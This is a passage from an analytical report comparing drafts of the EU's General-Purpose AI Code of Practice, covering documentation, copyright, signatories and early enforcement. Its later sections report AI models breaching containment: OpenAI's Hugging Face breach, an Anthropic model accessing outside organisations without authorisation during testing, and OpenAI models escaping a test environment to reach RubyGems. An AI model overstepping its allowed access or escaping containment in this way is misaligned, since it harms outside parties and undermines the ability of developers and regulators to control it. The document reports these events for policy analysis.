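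Nobody outside the company automatically sees the whole Form. The chairs explain in the European Commission's third draft that the AI Office has to request specific items, state its legal basis and purpose, and ask only for what is strictly necessary. National authorities have to go through the AI Office, whereas the second draft had providers give them the information on request. In the final text, national authorities also get less precise figures. If training a model took 2.4 × 10^25 operations, the AI Office can learn that number, but a national authority learns only the order of magnitude, 10^25.

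Downstream providers get their part of the information without asking, but that part shrank between the second draft and the final version. Under the second draft, a company building a medical chatbot in Estonian would have received a general description of the training data. In the European Commission's final version of the Form, the description of the data's subjects and languages is only for the authorities. Hugging Face complained in March 2025 that the third draft was "diminishing transparency requirements overall", to the disadvantage of smaller organisations.

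The final text partly remedies this by letting the chatbot company request any further information it needs to understand the model's abilities and limits. The provider normally has to answer within 14 days, whereas the third draft required an answer only in "a timely manner". But the final text shortens how long providers must keep old versions of the documentation, from ten years after the model's withdrawal to ten years after its release. For a model on the market from 2026 to 2030, the provider can delete the first version in 2036 instead of 2040.

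The public has no right to see the documentation under any of these versions. The chairs only ever encouraged providers to consider publishing it.

### From eleven copyright measures to five

Under the EU's 2019 copyright directive, a company may copy works for text and data mining (the automated analysis of large amounts of content) if it has lawful access to them and the rights holders have not opted out. Many opt out through robots.txt, a file where a website's operator lists pages that crawlers should not visit.

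The chairs merged the second draft's eleven copyright measures into six and then dropped one. The table compares the main duties.

| Subject | Second draft | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of the copyright policy | Publish | Encouraged to publish | Encouraged to publish |
| Information on crawlers and opt-outs | Publish | Reasonable measures to let rights holders obtain it | Publish, with automatic notice of updates |
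| Datasets from others | Reasonable efforts to obtain and check assurances | Reasonable efforts to learn whether crawlers obeyed robots.txt | No measure |
| Piracy sites | Reasonable measures to exclude widely known ones | Reasonable efforts to exclude officially recognised ones | Exclude officially recognised ones |
| Opt-outs in robots.txt | Obey | Obey | Obey |
| Other machine-readable opt-outs | Best efforts | Best efforts | Obey if standardised, or widely adopted and agreed |
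| Copied output | Best efforts to prevent close copies | Reasonable efforts to prevent repeated infringement | Appropriate safeguards against infringing copies |
| Complaints | Accept complaints about the use of works | Accept complaints about breaches of the Code | Accept and act on complaints about breaches of the Code |

None of the second draft's copyright KPIs had a numerical target. Most concerned documents, such as a record of the piracy sites a company had excluded. One concerned the standard-setting meetings a company had attended, but attendance is weak evidence of whether it respects opt-outs. The chairs moved some of the KPIs into the measures, including the requirement to describe the copyright policy in a single document. CEPIC's *From Bad to Worse* (2025), a protest by Europe's picture agencies, called the KPIs weak but argued that without them it would be nearly impossible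 to measure whether companies kept their promises. That is an exaggeration, since the policy document must still cover every measure, but a company no longer has to record which piracy sites it excludes.

### What companies publish

COMMUNIA's *3rd draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) described the transparency duties as "watered-down". COMMUNIA campaigns for the public domain and users' rights, so it often disagrees with rights holders, but it agreed with them on this subject. It argued that the opt-out system depends on creators being able to exercise and enforce their choice. It also thought a voluntary code could include only what providers were willing to sign.

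Commenting on the previous version in *2nd draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), COMMUNIA said that a published summary of a company's copyright policy should list the piracy sites it excludes, its crawlers, and the forms of opt-out it honours, with the date it began honouring each. The final text, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Copyright Chapter* (Peukert and Castets-Renard, 2025), requires companies to publish information on their crawlers and on how they comply with opt-outs, but does not require them to publish the list of piracy sites or a summary of the whole policy.

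COMMUNIA's *Our thoughts on the final version of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) nevertheless concluded that the final text had left behind "all public disclosure commitments". This is true of the policy summary, but companies still have to inform rights holders about crawlers and opt-outs "by making public such information". The third draft, in March, mentioned publication only as an example of how to inform them, so the chairs restored a duty they had softened.

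### Collecting and buying training data

The rules on datasets from other companies changed the most. Under the second draft, an AI company buying a dataset that a supplier had collected from the web would have tried to obtain assurances that the supplier had complied with copyright law. It would have checked whether those assurances were plausible and, if they were inadequate, examined random samples of the data. Under the third draft, it could have checked the supplier's website for a statement that the supplier's crawlers obeyed robots.txt. The final text has no measure on datasets from other companies.

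STM's *Joint statement on the third draft*, by a coalition of authors, performers and other rights holders, had already warned that the weaker check risked guiding providers towards infringement. According to COMMUNIA, the chair said at the last plenary that every category of stakeholder had criticised the due diligence duties. This criticism explains why the chairs rewrote the measure, but because rights holders had wanted a stricter check, it does not explain why the chairs dropped it.

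The deletion does not make it legal to use the photographs. The final chapter states that copyright law still applies to content other companies have collected, and that following the Code "does not constitute compliance" with that law. Photographers can therefore still sue, but they must first find out that their pictures were in the dataset.

The chairs' second draft committed companies to making reasonable efforts to ensure they had lawful access to protected works. Since the third draft, companies have instead promised not to get around technical barriers such as paywalls. CEPIC feared that this would make any content without a paywall seem free to use. COMMUNIA welcomed the change because it thought the earlier wording could conflict with the directive, and that only the EU's Court of Justice could define lawful access.

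The rule on piracy sites became firmer but covers fewer sites. The second draft would have required companies to take reasonable measures to exclude a pirate e-book site known to publishers, even if no court or authority had ruled on it. Under the final text, a company may crawl the site until there is an official finding, and must then exclude it even if it also has substantial legitimate uses. The second and third drafts would have exempted a site with such uses.

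The first draft encouraged companies to exclude sites on the Commission's piracy watch list. COMMUNIA's *Our analysis of the 1st draft of the General-Purpose AI Code* (2024) pointed out that this list only collects reports from stakeholders and contains no findings that anyone broke the law. Official findings are a better basis for deciding which sites to exclude.

### Opt-outs

All the drafts required companies to obey robots.txt, but it doesn't suit every rights holder. A photographer whose pictures appear on a newspaper's website can't edit that site's robots.txt file. She could instead add metadata to the image files reserving her rights. Under the second and third drafts, companies would only have had to make "best efforts" to respect such metadata. COMMUNIA reports that the chair defended the difference by saying robots.txt was the only technical solution in large-scale use.

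The second draft already required only best efforts on metadata, though CEPIC claimed that the third had "downgraded" it to that level. In July, the chairs made the duty firm. Companies must now comply with other machine-readable opt-outs if a standards body has adopted them, or if they are state of the art, widely used by rights holders and generally agreed in talks at EU level. COMMUNIA wrote that the experts had "finally answered our calls". The photographer benefits only if her form of metadata meets one of these conditions. Until it does, a company can ignore it without breaking this measure, though doing so may still break copyright law.

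A newspaper that opts out of AI training may worry about disappearing from the same company's search engine. The chairs encouraged companies to prevent this but never required it, and they later narrowed the wording. The third draft referred to any negative effect on how easily people can find the content, while the final text covers only effects on indexing that follow "directly" from the opt-out.

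### Copied output and complaints

A model can learn a song so closely that it reproduces the lyrics when a user asks for them. Under the second draft, companies would make best efforts to prevent this "overfitting", so that models would not generate infringing output "identical or recognisably similar" to protected works. COMMUNIA objected that similar output can be legal, for instance as parody or quotation.

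The third draft required only reasonable efforts to limit memorisation that led a model to infringe "repeatedly". The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) called this "a welcome relief", while CEPIC thought it implied that a single infringement might be acceptable. The chairs dropped both "repeatedly" and "reasonable efforts" from the final text, which requires companies to put in place appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards to prevent output that reproduces training content "in an infringing manner". The final wording is stricter than the third draft's, and it meets COMMUNIA's objection better than the second draft's because it covers only infringing copies.

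The complaints procedure improved too. Rights holders had called the third draft's version "an empty gesture" because it required companies to accept complaints but not to resolve them. The final text requires companies to act on complaints diligently and within a reasonable time, unless a complaint is manifestly unfounded or repeats an earlier one. It also covers small companies, which the second draft exempted.

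But the grounds for complaint are narrower than they were in the second draft, in December. Suppose a novelist discovers that a company trained its model on another firm's dataset, which contained her book. Under the second draft, she could have complained about the unauthorised use of her book. Now she can complain only that the company broke the Code, which no longer has a measure on such datasets, so she would have to argue that the company had failed to carry out its general copyright policy.

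### How rights holders judged the result

In March, the coalition behind STM's statement wrote that "no Code would be better" than the third draft. The final text at least partly met several of the coalition's objections, including those about opt-outs, information on crawlers and the handling of complaints. Even so, 40 organisations said on 30 July 2025 that they were dissatisfied. IFPI's *Joint statement by a broad coalition of rightsholders* (2025) denied that the Code struck a fair balance and called the outcome a betrayal of the Act's objectives. The signatories were also protesting against the Commission's guidelines and its template for training-data summaries, and they did not identify any copyright measure that had worsened since March.

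*Final AI Code of Practice Published*, by Culture Action Europe, a cultural network that took part in the drafting, was more specific and more positive. It found "notable gains for rightsholders" because the chairs had turned almost all the relevant "efforts" into commitments. Its list of measures did not mention the lost check on datasets. *A planned code of practice* (2025), by the Brussels think tank Bruegel, made the opposite objection to the third draft, calling it "unnecessarily restrictive" on copyright.

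The drafters answered in March that they had kept the core in a simpler form. That was true of the subjects covered, since every old measure had a successor in the European Commission's third draft. But the dataset check had lost most of its content, and publishing the policy summary had become voluntary. The drafters' description fits the final text better, except that the final text has no measure on datasets.

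### Comparison with the safety chapter

Up to March 2025, the copyright and safety rules changed in much the same way, as the chairs dropped the KPIs and stopped requiring companies to publish by default. Between the third draft and the final text, nearly every duty on testing, security and release became weaker in at least one respect, while most of the copyright duties became firmer. The documentation rules became stricter in one respect and looser in another, with a new deadline for answering downstream providers but less precise figures for national authorities.

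The claim that the Code grew weaker with each version is therefore wrong about copyright. Rights holders' own large lobby may be part of the reason, and the chairs' changes in July addressed several of the rights holders' published complaints. The same companies negotiated over both the copyright and safety chapters, so if their pressure explains why the safety chapter was weakened late in the drafting, they either pushed less hard on copyright or met more resistance there.

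## Whether the final text asks more than companies already did

A code can be weakened during drafting and still require more of companies than they did before it. Its effect also depends on compliance, since even a strict code can change very little if companies ignore it. Comparing the drafts therefore can't show how much the Code changed what companies do. That requires evidence of what they had promised before the Code, what they have done since signing it, and what the AI Office has made them do.

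### What companies had already promised

The closest thing to a baseline is *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a study hosted by the University of Oxford's AI Governance Initiative. Its eight authors, who include Campos, searched the public documents of more than a dozen companies for passages relevant to the measures under the third draft's 16 safety and security commitments. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, and the documents included model cards and frontier safety frameworks. In these frameworks, developers explain how they will handle severe risks from their most advanced models. For most of the measures, the study found relevant passages from at least five companies.

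This precedent makes it hard to dismiss the third draft as a list of untried ideas, and it supports the Ada Lovelace Institute's view that the draft drew largely on what companies already did. But five is fewer than half of the companies in the study, so a measure with this much precedent could still be new to most of them. For the remaining measures, the study found such passages from four companies or fewer.

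A company can also commit to less in a relevant passage of its policy than the matching measure requires. Suppose the policy says that the company works with outside testers "where appropriate". That is a precedent for external assessment, but the third draft required external assessment unless the company could show that its model was safe enough, so the company would have had to change what it did. Stelling and colleagues do not claim otherwise, and they say that their report is not meant to indicate legal compliance.

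The study has two other limits. Companies' documents record what they promise, which may be more or less than what they do. The chairs also changed the text after March 2025, for example by dropping the named security level and adding the rule that a company may proceed only if it has found the risks acceptable. The study is therefore better evidence about the Code's general approach than about how demanding the final text is.

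Specialists' praise for the final text suggests where it went furthest beyond existing practice. Papadatos pointed to estimating the probability and severity of harm, and Campos to the rules on who inside a company is responsible for risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines those rules, which form Commitment 8. A company must assign four responsibilities (risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance) and give the people who hold them enough staff, money, information and computing power. According to the report, these measures reflect best practice in other safety-critical industries. The chairs therefore did more here than copy the most careful AI developers.

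But the report also shows how unclear the duty is. It examines how companies should interpret Commitment 8 and what they should do first. It finds that the measure assigning the four responsibilities most needs clarification, and includes a detailed checklist for it. The report came out in October 2026, more than a year after the duties began to apply, so until then companies had to work out for themselves what the duties required.

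### Who signed

In early August 2026, the European Commission listed 21 signatories to the whole Code. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, along with smaller developers such as Aleph Alpha, Cohere and Pleias. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list either.

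The safety chapter is relevant only to signatories whose models carry systemic risk, so it covers fewer companies than signed the code. Most of the smaller signatories probably have no such model. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the three companies whose models the chairs gave as examples of such models, all signed.

Signatures are poor evidence of how strict the Code is. A company might sign because the Code requires little that is new, or because not signing would mean more work, with a gap analysis and more questions from the AI Office. xAI's choice is slightly better evidence. It accepted the safety chapter, which is the longest and most detailed, and rejected the two short ones, so it apparently did not find the safety duties the hardest to accept. This fits the critics' view that the chairs had made those duties tolerable for industry, but xAI may also have already met most of them.

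The signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the Code consistently. Many duties depend on words like "appropriate", so what the taskforce's members agree could affect how much the Code requires in practice.

### What signatories have changed

Two days before the Commission gained the power to impose fines, Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI had publicly explained how its safety, security and transparency work aligns with the Code. Such a statement can show that a company's practices match the Code, but not that the Code caused them.

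OpenAI had four governance practices in place before the chairs published their first draft in November 2024: testing before release, system cards, a network of outside testers and the Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. Gao describes a blog post in which OpenAI named these as the foundations of its governance, in connection with a separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content. OpenAI may have expanded them since, for instance by testing for longer or giving outsiders better access, but a list of practices would not show that.

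It is unclear how much Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the other signatories changed their Frameworks because of the Code. Comparing each company's policy before and after August 2025 would show what changed but not why, since companies also revise their policies when they build more capable models or a competitor does something new. The best evidence would be the full Frameworks and Model Reports, which companies send to the AI Office but need not publish. The chairs weakened the duty to publish, which made it harder for outsiders to tell whether the rest of the Code works.

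Independent assessment faces the same obstacle. In November 2026 The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the signatories want the EU to be able to verify those declarations, for example on computing power and test results. Otherwise, the AI Office could receive a complete set of reports and still not know whether the tests behind them were any good.

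### The first four months of enforcement

Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, describes the AI Office's approach in the first year as "very cooperative" (Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Since 2 August 2026, the Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order a company to take corrective measures and restrict a model's access to the market. The Commission can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

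So far, the office has mostly asked questions. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Virkkunen told the news site Euractiv that they went to some developers of the most advanced models, but not all, because the Commission was already in close contact with the others. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked how companies prevent people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they give external evaluators, and how they monitor models after release. The final text leaves companies a good deal of discretion on these subjects, so the answers could help the office decide what counts as adequate.

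The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. The companies were developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions on copyright. The duty to publish that summary is among the easiest in the Act to check, and it had applied to new models for a year. At least nine of these companies had not signed the Code, since it had only 22 signatories, counting xAI. That does not show that signatories behave better, because some of them may have received the same request.

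The most serious cases began in summer 2026 with OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Independent scientists who advise the office contributed questions. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the two companies had to account for every instance in which a model breached containment, say whether the EU was affected, and explain what they had since changed in their risk assessment and their safety and security practices.

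In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Four months is too short to call this weak enforcement, since a regulator normally collects evidence before it accuses anyone. But with the process at this stage, nobody outside the Commission yet knows what the AI Office would treat as a breach of the Code's flexible duties.

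### Whether the rules cover models in testing

The incidents have also exposed doubt about whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment, a question raised in Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Commission says that providers' duties on systemic risk apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run. Some lawyers disagree because the Act exempts research. In an interview for Soares's *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026), Gianmarco Gori of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel called the Act "product legislation" because it is built around placing products on the market.

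Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that regulators could instead examine whether OpenAI and Anthropic are keeping the commitments they made in the Code. Both have promised to reassess risks after serious incidents and to add safeguards when risks are no longer acceptable. This would be a good use of the Code because it gives the AI Office specific questions to ask. But the Code adds no duties to those in the Act, so a promise about models in testing is hard to enforce if the Act does not cover those models.

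This disagreement also affects the charge of dilution, because the chairs loosened several duties that apply during training between the third draft and the final text, including the safeguard checks at each milestone. Keeping the stricter wording would give the AI Office a stronger case now if the Commission is right about the Act, but if the lawyers are right, it would have made little difference to a company that chose to ignore it.

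### Incident reporting at OpenAI, before and after

Incident reporting is easier to compare than most duties, because a company has either filed a report or not. Before 2 August 2025, the Act did not require OpenAI to tell the AI Office about a serious incident. Since then it has, and the Code, which OpenAI signed in full, sets the deadlines.

OpenAI's record under these rules is mixed. Euractiv reported that the company notified the EU of the Hugging Face breach under the Act, though Benifei's complaint about the company's blog post suggests that the notification may have come after the public announcement. Earlier, in May 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes Ruby software. Soares writes that the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to submit a report the Act required on that incident. If the incident was a serious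 cybersecurity breach, the Code's deadline for reporting it was five days.

The notification about Hugging Face suggests that the new rules had some effect, since a year and a half earlier OpenAI could have kept such an incident from the AI Office without breaking the Act. But this comparison is stronger evidence that OpenAI's duty changed than that its conduct did, because it includes no similar incident from before August 2025. It also can't separate the Code's effect from the Act's. The Act would have required OpenAI to report serious incidents even if it had never signed the Code, which mainly added the deadline.

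The RubyGems case is awkward for both sides of the dispute. The chairs made incident reporting stricter during the drafting, so dilution can't explain why OpenAI filed no report. But the chairs' defenders could cite the fixed reporting deadline as proof that the Code has firm rules, and that deadline did not produce a report. In May the Commission could not yet impose fines, and its first-year leniency towards signatories still applied, so an incident that happened now would be a better test of whether the deadline works.

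The replies from OpenAI and Anthropic may eventually provide better evidence on the other duties. But the Commission asked what the companies had changed because of the incidents, not because of the Code. Even if the companies list many improvements, they may have made them more out of embarrassment at being caught, or to avoid a fine, than because of the Code.
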